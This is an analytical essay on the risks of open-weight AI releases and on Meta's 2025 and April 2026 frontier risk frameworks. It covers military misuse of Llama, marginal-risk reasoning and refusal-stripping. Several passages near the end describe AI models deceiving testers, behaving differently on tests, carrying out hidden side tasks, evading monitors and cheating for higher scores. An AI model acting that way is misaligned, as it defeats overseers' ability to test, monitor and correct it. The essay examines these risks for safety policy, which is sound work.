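Filters, monitoring and investigations cost money for as long as a closed model is available. A developer that publishes its weights avoids these costs when people use the model elsewhere. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models "shift the burden of risk management downstream to users and communities".

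In November 2024, Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* made this charge against Meta. The safety layer Meta advertised for Llama was an optional download, and Meta could not cut off anyone who broke its rules. Meta's own researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time in some tests. They wrote that they expected guardrails to be standard wherever people deployed the model, which Transformer called wishful thinking. That criticism seems fair for misuse, since people who intend harm were the least likely to install a guardrail.

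Open release does not have to mean less work beforehand, since a developer could put the resources it saves on monitoring into more testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were running rigorous safety evaluations. They may have been running them without publishing the evidence, and the paper came out before Meta gave Muse Spark Open its extra safety training.

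None of these critics estimates the saving, either. It may be modest for Meta, which has to protect the models in its own apps anyway. The incentive probably matters more than the amount. When a downloaded model lacks a safeguard, most of the resulting harm falls on people other than Meta.

### Helping other developers catch up

Critics also charge that open release helps competing AI developers move faster. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model would have cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million at the price of renting the hardware. Anyone who downloaded it got the trained model for free and could use it to answer a 750-word prompt for a few cents at most.

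Safety researchers and criminals were among those who benefited from open release. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to draw up their list of suspicious terms. Transformer cites Indiana University research that found many of the AI hacking tools on the dark web ran on altered versions of Llama 2.

In the best-known case, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and hoped later to use it for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. Reuters identifies the model as Llama 2 but gives its release date as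 February 2023, which is when Llama 1 came out. If it was Llama 1, Meta had not offered the weights for general download.

The reporters also found a paper in which researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare. Another paper they found described using Llama to process data for the police.

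Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy, which bans military applications. Pomfret and Pang observed that Meta had few ways to enforce the policy, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, later made the same point about Llama 3. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let the American military use its models.

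Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave a better answer. She said that ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say how they had measured their claim that it beat some rival models. But Pineau's comparison partly supports the critics, since the researchers could manage with so few dialogues because Meta had already done the expensive training. Her answer does suggest that ChatBIT was probably not much more capable than the Llama model it was built on, which was far from the best available in 2024.

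By October 2026 Meta was presenting foreign use as an advantage. TechCentral.ie reported that Wang expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and saw its influence abroad as a good outcome. Meta can consistently welcome civilian developers there and forbid use by the army, but in practice it can't give the developers the weights without also making them available to the army.

How much this speeds up the race is less certain. Seger and colleagues expected open release to help most with finding new uses for models and least with advancing the frontier, which takes money, chips, data and staff that few organisations have. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar", because China's best AI scientists already worked so closely with America's.

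The charge therefore seems stronger as a claim about followers than about leaders. Followers can still matter, because free weights might bring another team into the race. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model where no team knows its rivals' capabilities, adding a third team to a two-team race at full enmity cuts each team's safety from half of its capability to a third.

### How much more care an open release needs

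A mistake does more harm when a release can't be undone, but that doesn't mean anyone has made one. In the worked example, a closed developer with a 13.5% chance of missing the flaw faces an average of 5.4 days of exposure. An open developer would have to cut that chance to 1% to match this. Calling the open release a shortcut would be fair if its developer tested only as much as the closed one, but wrong if it tested enough to reach 1%, because it would then be taking more care than its closed rival.

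Tse and colleagues turn this into a rule for developers. They say an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, and that developers should judge it by what a skilled group could make it do after further training. They ask for much lighter checks on models well below the frontier. This would allow many open releases, and they assume in their framework that Zhipu and others will continue to make them.

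Seger and colleagues argue that publishing a weakness helps defenders when attackers would have found it anyway, when many people can work on a fix, and when the fix is effective and spreads easily. Ordinary software usually meets these conditions, but AI models often don't, because developers may not know what causes a fault and their fixes tend to be partial. They conclude that openness favours attackers, but call this conclusion tentative because the balance varies from model to model.

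They also suggest ways to get some of the benefits of openness with less risk. A developer could give outside researchers deeper access through a special interface, pay the public to report faults, or release a model in stages. None of these fully replaces open weights. A developer that chooses who gets access may favour friendly researchers or those who serve its commercial interests.

Staged release also gives rivals time to win customers, which is likely to hurt a trailing developer especially. If its model is already two months behind the best and the leaders keep up their pace, a two-month wait leaves it four months behind. A trailing developer therefore has a stronger reason than a leader to skip staged release, the step that would do most to limit the harm from a mistake. However, staged release also prevents less harm if equally capable models are already free to download.

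## The case that a trailing open model adds little danger

People who accept that nobody can recall open weights may still think a particular release does no harm. If a criminal can already download a better model from a Chinese company, a slightly weaker one from Meta isn't much help. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

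### How to work out what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, for assessing how much harm open models add. The assessor first names a threat, including who would carry it out and how. The assessor then establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models and what defences exist against it. The next two steps are to examine the evidence that open models add to the harm and to judge how easily society could defend against the addition. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

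An alarming result can seem much less alarming when existing risks and defences are considered. A model that explains something about a virus adds little danger if Wikipedia explains it too, and a spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One was Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which Kapoor and colleagues thought offered no evidence of marginal risk. They considered the six studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong. They then analyzed two threats themselves.

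| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to governments, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
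| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first, add layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Social media platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open model | Clear harm; users can tune an open model to depict a particular person |
| Ease of defence | Fairly good, since AI also improves defenders' tools | Poor, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
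| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | Misuse of models already released will continue |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

Nobody can withdraw the weights in either case, yet the results are opposite.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is badly out of date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI offers that model only to approved security customers, so the assumption about better access still holds for them. That assumption would fail if someone published the weights of an equally good model.

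Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies from 2024 in which using a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those studies could only test models available by then, and they concern information rather than the laboratory work that may be the harder part.

The paper's 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, whose employers had an interest in open release. But they acknowledged that the method cannot weigh added risk against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. A finding of low marginal risk is therefore not enough to justify a release.

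Five months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used a similar marginal-risk analysis and concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency was not very confident about the future. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The NTIA recommended collecting evidence and keeping the option to restrict access later.

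### Which models Meta has to trail

The argument works for a trailing developer if its model trails another open model, but it can fail if the model trails only closed ones. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI. A leading closed model could raise that to 4% if it answered everything, but its safeguards hold the figure to 2.3%. A new open model is less capable, but the attacker can strip out its refusals and succeed 3% of the time, 0.7 percentage points more than with the closed model. If another open model already raises the rate to 3.2%, the new one adds nothing.

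Trailing other open models is therefore a much better defence of an open release than trailing OpenAI or Anthropic, which is a poor defence unless those companies' safeguards are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues allow for that possibility and ask assessors to examine how well a closed model's protections work.

Muse Spark Open trails several other open models. By Meta's figures, it scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, against 46 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) also placed it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and roughly level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and GLM-5.3 on 18 August, so a stronger open model than Meta's had already been available for three months.

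Later independent scores also put Meta behind. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new edition of its index, 60% of which is based on tests with private questions or held-out answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model, with a score of 46. In November, Artificial Analysis wrote that Inkling 2 Small, an American model with a score of 31, would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its developer published the weights. If the ranking includes Muse Spark Open, Meta's model must score below 31, more than 15 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scores from the old and new editions aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean that Meta's model got worse.

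Kimi K3.1 Pro is a doubtful baseline, however, because its developer had not yet published its weights either, so attackers could not download them. Among models whose weights were available, Artificial Analysis put an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 in front.

The distance between open and closed models is harder to measure. NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models take to match leading closed ones, according to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The gap in index points is only a rough measure of that delay and depends heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at 6 points in April. When the tests changed in October, it went from 3 points to 12. PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 65, which would make the gap 19 points if no better open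 model had appeared by then.

Open models may have done better on public tests because their developers could prepare for them, which could explain the October jump. The new edition also covers different tasks, so the jump doesn't prove this. But it is a reason not to base a safety decision on a difference of a few points.

### What a general score leaves out

The index's October edition also has no test of how much a model helps someone attack a power station or make a pathogen. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A model could be seven points behind overall and still be the best available for one dangerous task. To show that Muse Spark Open adds little danger, Meta would need to compare it with GLM-5.3 on such tasks, after removing both models' refusals.

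The right baseline also depends on the attacker's hardware. For someone with a desktop computer, it is the best model that already runs on one. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop. If that is true, the model adds something for people who want to work privately and can afford the hardware, though they could already rent time on bigger machines. Muse Glimmer is far weaker but needs much less hardware, so it should be compared with other models that run on similar machines.

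Meta's advertising complicates the marginal-risk argument. The company has to tell developers what its model offers that others don't, but to show that the release adds little danger, it has to argue that people could easily have used something else. Both can be true, since a convenient licence helps a business and makes no difference to a criminal, but each advertised advantage should be checked in case it also helps attackers.

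Lambert also points out that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. A determined attacker will presumably take the best model regardless of where it comes from, but accidents depend on how many people use a model and for what. If a hospital that would have used no AI adopts Muse Spark Open, any mistakes the model makes there are new, even though a better Chinese model was already available.

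More use could also reduce risk. Lambert estimates that Meta's extra safety training lowered the model's score on the index by about one point. People who switch to it from a less careful model may be safer than before, though this benefit comes from ordinary users rather than attackers.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection to the marginal-risk view is that small additions accumulate. Suppose again that an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI, and that a developer may release a model only if it adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. Five open models then come out in succession, each adding 0.2 points.

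| Model | Attacker's chance of success | Added since the previous model | Added since there was no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 2.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 2.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fourth | 2.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

Every model passes if its developer compares it with the one before. Together, though, the models add 1.0 point, twice the limit, and attacks succeed 50% more often than they did at the start. If the developer had compared each model with the original baseline, the rule would have stopped the third. Smaller steps make the problem worse, since a developer that releases ten models adding 0.1 points each passes every test more easily and still adds 1.0 point in total.

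*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this way of judging open releases, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". One of its concerns is that an open release raises the baseline permanently, whereas withdrawing a closed model lowers it again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. It adds that most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against a stable baseline, while AI developers each choose their own. Meta also has to choose a baseline in its frameworks.

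Comparing a release with a world without AI can mislead a developer. If a stronger model is already free to download, Meta would not prevent any attacks by keeping a weaker one private. Comparing its model with those already available shows Meta what difference its own release would make. A government needs to know how much danger the whole series of releases has created, which requires the comparison with a world without AI. If it relied only on developers' comparisons with existing models, it would never find a reason to object to a release, even if the releases together had created serious danger.

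In the example, each of the five models was the strongest open one when it came out. A model that trails other open models doesn't give attackers a better option than they already have, so the objection has little force against Muse Spark Open. It has more force against Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta presented that model in July 2024 as the first open model at the frontier.

Two developers can also take turns publishing models, each slightly better than the last, and each developer can correctly say that its own release added very little. Competition makes this more likely. Lambert describes Reflection and Mistral announcing their scores in October, and Meta then publishing the weights of a smarter model before either company had published its own. If Meta's release leads a rival to publish a stronger model sooner, Meta has contributed to a danger that a comparison on release day would not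 show.

### When the developer catches up

The second objection is that the defence lasts only as long as the developer stays behind, and Meta is spending a great deal to stop trailing. In October 2026 its closed Muse Wonder Full scored 56, ten points above the best Chinese open model at the time. If Meta had published those weights, it could not have argued that attackers already had something as good.

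The argument therefore supports opening a model weaker than other open ones while keeping the best model closed, as Meta did that month, but not a general policy of openness. It also makes Meta's decisions depend on what other companies release. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, Meta's next open release could be the strongest open model available even if Meta hadn't changed its approach. If they published something better than Muse Wonder Full, the same argument would permit Meta to open Muse Wonder Full too, however dangerous it was.

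Defenders of open release can reply that no great harm followed the last time an open model caught up with the frontier. Meta presented Llama 3.1 405B as frontier-level, people have been able to download it for more than two years, and nobody has publicly tied a catastrophe to it. This is fair evidence against the prediction that models of that strength would quickly cause disasters, but weaker evidence about rare disasters.

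Suppose a released model had a fixed chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year. The chance of seeing none in two years would be:

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 98% |

Two years without a catastrophe make a yearly chance of 50% look unlikely, but they barely distinguish 10% from 1%. Someone who began by thinking 10% and 1% equally likely should now think the 10% figure about 45% likely. Yet a 10% chance of catastrophe every year would be an appalling risk to take.

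These figures rest on the assumption that people would recognise the model's part in a catastrophe. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model can't trace a particular misuse back to its source. Reporters learned of Chinese military research on Llama because the researchers had published papers about it, but criminals rarely publish accounts of what they do. People would notice a large biological attack, but investigators might never find out whether the attackers had used a model, or which one. Smaller harms, such as fraud, could continue for years without anyone linking them to Llama.

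The record also concerns a model from 2024. If a model must reach some level of skill before it helps much with a weapon, harmless releases below that level are little evidence that the first one above it will be harmless too. The 81 Firefox flaws suggest that the best models have improved a good deal since Llama 3.1, at least at hacking.

Researchers can run uplift studies before any disaster happens. They could give one group the new model with its refusals removed, a second group the best open model already available, and a third group no AI, then set all three the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the release adds, and comparing the first with the third would show the total gain over no AI, including the help that earlier models already gave.

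## What Meta's risk frameworks commit it to

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta first set out when it would hold a model back. The framework lists uplift studies among the tests Meta may run before releasing a model. Meta linked the framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

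The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta published its framework about a week before it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, expected several more such documents within days. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that companies were trying to look as if they were meeting the Seoul commitments in time.

### Outcomes, scenarios and ratings

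Meta (2025) starts from six catastrophes it wants to prevent and works back to how an AI model might contribute to them. Three involve computers: an automated break-in at a well-protected company, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and scams large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other three involve chemical and biological weapons: people with little or moderate skill obtaining known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups making high-impact biological weapons like those already known, and well-resourced groups developing new ones.

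An outcome belongs on the list only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm must be large and devastating, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

For each catastrophic outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, each essential to bringing it about. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill learns enough to carry out complex biological work. Meta then lists enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need to help. Here, these include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level skill in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material clearly to non-experts.

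Meta rates the model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario.

| Rating | What the model would do | Who may have access | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift towards any scenario | Depends on the release plan | Release |
| High | Give significant uplift, but not enable any scenario | A core research team | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
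| Critical | Uniquely enable at least one scenario, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | A small number of experts | Stop development; look for safeguards and for other barriers to catastrophe |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

### One model's path through the 2025 framework

Suppose Meta is training a model that turns out to be good at biology. Meta has already chosen a reference class of comparable models, its own and others', to know roughly what to expect. It tests an early version for the enabling capabilities. If the model does badly, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring it. If it does well, Meta assesses it more closely and may run an uplift study.

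In the study, Meta compares people who have the new model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. For example, 20% of the control group might succeed at a harmless stand-in task, compared with 32% of the people with the new model.

The framework has no rule for deciding whether those 12 percentage points are significant. In a footnote, Meta says the science of evaluation is too weak to support definitive numbers, so experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the final judgement. If they find the uplift insignificant, the model is rated moderate risk and Meta may publish its weights. If they find it significant, the model is rated high risk and stays inside the company while Meta adds safeguards.

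Meta can therefore still release a model rated high risk once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Its listed safeguards are fine-tuning, filters against misuse, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking some countries, and staged release. Filters and country blocks have no effect on a downloaded copy, so an open release would have to rely mainly on fine-tuning and staged release.

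If nobody in the control group succeeds but several people with the model do, the model may uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta promises to pause development while it investigates. It adds what safeguards it can and checks whether another barrier would still keep the scenario from leading to the catastrophe. For example, an attacker who can plan the laboratory work might be unable to produce the agent in quantity. If Meta finds such a barrier, it adds a new scenario to the framework and rates the model again, possibly as high risk.

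This procedure makes sense if the barrier is real. But it lets Meta rewrite its test after a model has failed it, and the framework leaves Meta to judge whether the barrier is real.

Finally, a leadership team reviews the risk that remains after safeguards. It can approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. For any model below critical risk, Meta also weighs the benefits.

### Where the 2025 framework was weak

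Stein-Perlman complained that Meta gave no details on risk assessment. The example supports him, since two honest committees could look at the same study and give different ratings. Meta defends this by arguing that a precise number would be misleading when the tests are so immature. That is a reasonable argument against basing a final verdict on a number, but a weaker one against using a number as a trigger, since even a rough number can determine when a company must start testing more rigorously. Meta adopted triggers of that kind fourteen months later.

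He also drew attention to the control group, whose members may use existing AI models. The study therefore measures marginal risk, and the baseline rises whenever any developer releases a better model. The "net new" criterion worked the same way. If another company's model made mass automated scams cheap, they would no longer be net new, and Meta could drop them from the list.

"Uniquely enable" is even harder to satisfy. If two companies have equally capable models, an attacker could use either, so neither model is essential. A developer could therefore avoid a critical rating because a rival had already built an equally capable model. That would be reasonable if the rival's model were just as easy to misuse, but a closed model with strong safeguards might be harder to misuse.

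Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, doubted that "high" and "critical" risk really differ. On paper, "high" means significant uplift, a big improvement in someone's chances of success, and "critical" means unique enablement of an outcome that would not happen otherwise. The two are harder to separate when outcomes are uncertain. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%, the uplift is plainly significant. It is unclear whether the model also uniquely enables the attack, because nine in ten successful attacks would not have happened without it, yet the attacker could still have succeeded alone. The distinction mattered because, under the framework, Meta would stop development only at "critical."

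The framework also covered misuse by people but not loss of control, in which an AI system itself escapes human direction. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than theoretical risks. It recognized that a deceptive model could make its tests unreliable and that automated AI research could make models more dangerous, but neither deception nor automated research was enough by itself to give a model a worse risk rating.

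The framework could also exclude models clearly behind the leading ones, however dangerous their weights might be once public. In the introduction, Meta applies the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while in the glossary it defines frontier AI as models that exceed them. This gap matters especially for a developer that trails its competitors.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

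Meta replaced the document on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous". Most of the text is more rigorous, but the measures attached to the ratings are not.

| Subject | 2025 framework | April 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Adds models more capable than Meta's own earlier ones in a risk area, and very large training runs | Tighter |
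| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Adds loss of control | Tighter |
| Standard for "high" | Gives significant uplift | Could substantially contribute to a scenario | Probably tighter |
| Measure for "high" | Do not release; reduce risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce risk to moderate or lower | Similar, with a more permissive default |
| Standard for "critical" | Would uniquely enable a scenario, without adequate mitigation | Adds models whose continued development could contribute to a scenario | Tighter |
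| Measure for "critical" | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| "Net new" outcomes | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Public reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

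Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome. A model that raises an attacker's chances from 1% to 10% would surely meet that definition. Meta also changed "would" to "could" in the ratings, which makes it harder to excuse a model by arguing that the danger is uncertain. The framework still uses "uniquely enable", but only as one of two grounds for a critical rating. The other covers danger before release, such as theft of the weights or the model acting on its own inside Meta.

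The wider definition of frontier AI largely closes the gap in coverage of trailing developers. A model now qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, even if OpenAI has a more capable one. It also qualifies if it is at least as advanced as a model that Meta has judged capable, without safeguards, of contributing substantially to a scenario.

A model also qualifies if its training uses at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though that test may miss efficient models. Training on text takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 42 billion parameters at a time, as Muse Spark Open does, would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count, but a model like this would more likely qualify through its abilities. It could still fail to qualify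 if it were weaker than both Meta's existing models and any model Meta has judged dangerous.

### Whether Meta still promises to stop

The clearest loosening is the change from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", but a company that followed either policy closely would halt development until it had safeguards that worked. In 2025 Meta called a model critical only if it could not mitigate the risk, and it could resume work after finding adequate safeguards. In April 2026 it promised not to continue developing a critical model until it had completed its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also explained that locking down such a model's weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

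Meta dropped the automatic pause. Under the 2025 framework, Meta had to pause while it investigated any model that merely appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. The April framework instead gives conditions for continuing, but states them in two different ways. The explanation requires risk to be moderate or lower, while the table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define. A manager under pressure to finish a model could rely on the table's looser wording.

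The April framework is still compatible with the Seoul promise if Meta follows the stricter wording, but if Meta follows the table, compatibility depends on what its managers find acceptable.

### Baselines and the new cyber scenarios

The "net new" criterion now partly solves the moving-baseline problem. An outcome stays on the list if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release cannot remove it.

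Meta also changed the baseline in its cyber scenarios. In 2025 it asked whether an attack using AI would be quicker or much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market. But criminals use AI too, which should lower their prices and make each new model's advantage look smaller. In April 2026 Meta instead compared the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

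Even this baseline is ambiguous. Meta's glossary defines frontier AI as a model that Meta is developing for deployment, so read literally, the comparison is with a world that lacks Meta's new model but has everyone else's. The "net new" criterion suggests that Meta meant the term to cover other developers' models too. However, Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models. Meta could therefore put an outcome on its list by imagining a world without AI, then find that its own model adds little to what existing models already make possible. Outsiders could see the difference only if Meta published both comparisons.

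The targets in the cyber scenarios also became easier to attack. The 2025 break-in scenario involved a fully patched network with the best available protection. The April version involves an environment with security typical of its kind, so a model that could cripple hospitals with ordinary defences might count. But Meta added a requirement that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The scam scenario no longer requires a model to run the whole fraud. Automating parts of it, such as choosing victims or moving money, can be enough if this makes fraud much cheaper or faster on a large scale.

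### The tests Meta can now fail

The April framework sets a numerical threshold for hacking. Meta begins by testing a model on simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to break into a single machine or solve a self-contained puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Meta measures pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. If it scores 75% or above in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk high and will not deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete.

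The 75% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. A model that solves a puzzle with probability *p* on each try has a pass@10 of 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. So a model that fails seven times out of eight will come close to triggering the harder tests. This is a sensible design for an early warning, since an attacker can also try ten times.

Meta gives examples of results on the harder tests that would confirm a high rating. One is the model breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. Another is the model writing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software, where an attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

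For biology, Meta publishes figures for safeguards but not for the dangerous ability itself. Before releasing a model above the lowest rating, Meta wants evidence that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Its illustrative standard on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, is a refusal or safe answer at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around refusals. Meta says it may raise these figures for more capable models or riskier deployments.

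The second figure seems low. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried such tricks five times would get at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But a model may refuse the worst questions every time and fail only on milder ones, which would make the same score much less worrying. The score alone therefore can't establish whether the risk is really "moderate or lower", because that depends on which questions the model answers unsafely.

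Meta takes a different approach to loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It looks at two controls that many routes to disaster would have to defeat, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow. These controls are testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

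Meta examines a model more closely if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, change its behaviour on important tests, or carry out a hidden side task while doing its main job well. Meta then checks whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer or evade monitors undetected. It also tests the model's tendencies, with illustrative pass marks of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. These marks are lenient for a model that has already shown it might be able to deceive its testers, but Meta treats them as one part of a wider assessment and expects to revise them.

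Meta also withholds some of its risk tests from the teams that train its models, to reduce the chance that a model does well on the tests because it was trained for them.

### Conditions for publishing the weights

The April framework rates open and closed models on the same scale, but it rates each model for a particular form of deployment and tests it harder if people will be able to alter it. The same model can therefore get a higher rating for open release than for closed release. This is close to Tse and colleagues' recommendation to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

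When a model is available only through Meta's products or interface, testers give it tools and supporting software and try to get around its refusals. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also promises to train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable an outsider could make it, and to judge safeguards on the assumption that attackers can keep training the model. Both promises also apply to closed models that customers can fine-tune through an interface.

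In the biology example, Meta would have to train the model on relevant material and measure the result, rather than rely on the version it planned to publish. If the trained version could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, the open release would be rated high risk. Meta could then release the model openly only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, even if people retrain it.

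Refusals alone are unlikely to meet this condition, because researchers have repeatedly trained them away. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data might work, at least for some areas of biology. If no safeguard meets the condition and Meta applies its wording strictly, it should not publish the weights of a high-risk model, even though it no longer calls the rule "do not release".

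How strict the condition is in practice depends on how hard Meta's testers try. The framework sets no minimum for the number of training steps, the cost of the hardware or the quality of the data. An afternoon's fine-tuning and a month-long effort by specialists could both count as capability training but produce different ratings. Meta promises to describe its methods and the time and resources they took, so outside experts should be able to judge the effort from a full preparedness report.

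Several of Meta's other safeguards stop applying once someone downloads the model. For a model with strong hacking abilities, Meta promises to test again with filters, limits on use, identity checks and abuse monitoring in place, where the form of deployment allows them. It will also consider giving defenders access first. After release, it will monitor how well its safeguards work and keep improving them, but once the weights are public, it can do this only for the copies it hosts. The framework doesn't require Meta to host a model for any period before releasing the weights.

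### What the preparedness reports must contain

Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, whether open or closed. The report must cover Meta's risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. It must also include results for comparable models, known problems that could make the tests unreliable, and bad behaviour that training encouraged, such as cheating to earn a higher score. Meta may remove trade secrets or information it has legal reasons to withhold, but it promises to explain what it removes as far as it safely can.

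The reports must also compare the model with human experts where suitable figures exist and describe how Meta protects the weights. Meta will also write a model spec, a separate document that sets out how it intends each frontier model to behave, and publish tests of how well the model complies.

Meta must update a report promptly if the risk changes significantly. One example it gives is a model that moves from closed deployment to open release. This promise is useful because Meta first hosts models and later publishes some of them, and a report on the closed version would have assessed the risk with Meta's filters and account controls in place.

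The commitment is weak on timing because Meta promises to publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean after release. When it launched Muse Wonder in October, it said a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available soon. If Meta did the same with an open model, critics might not find problems until people had already downloaded the weights.

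### Who approves a release

In 2025 Meta left the final decision to an unnamed "leadership team". Under the April framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and the director runs the process under the officer's supervision. One passage lets either of them approve a model for deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

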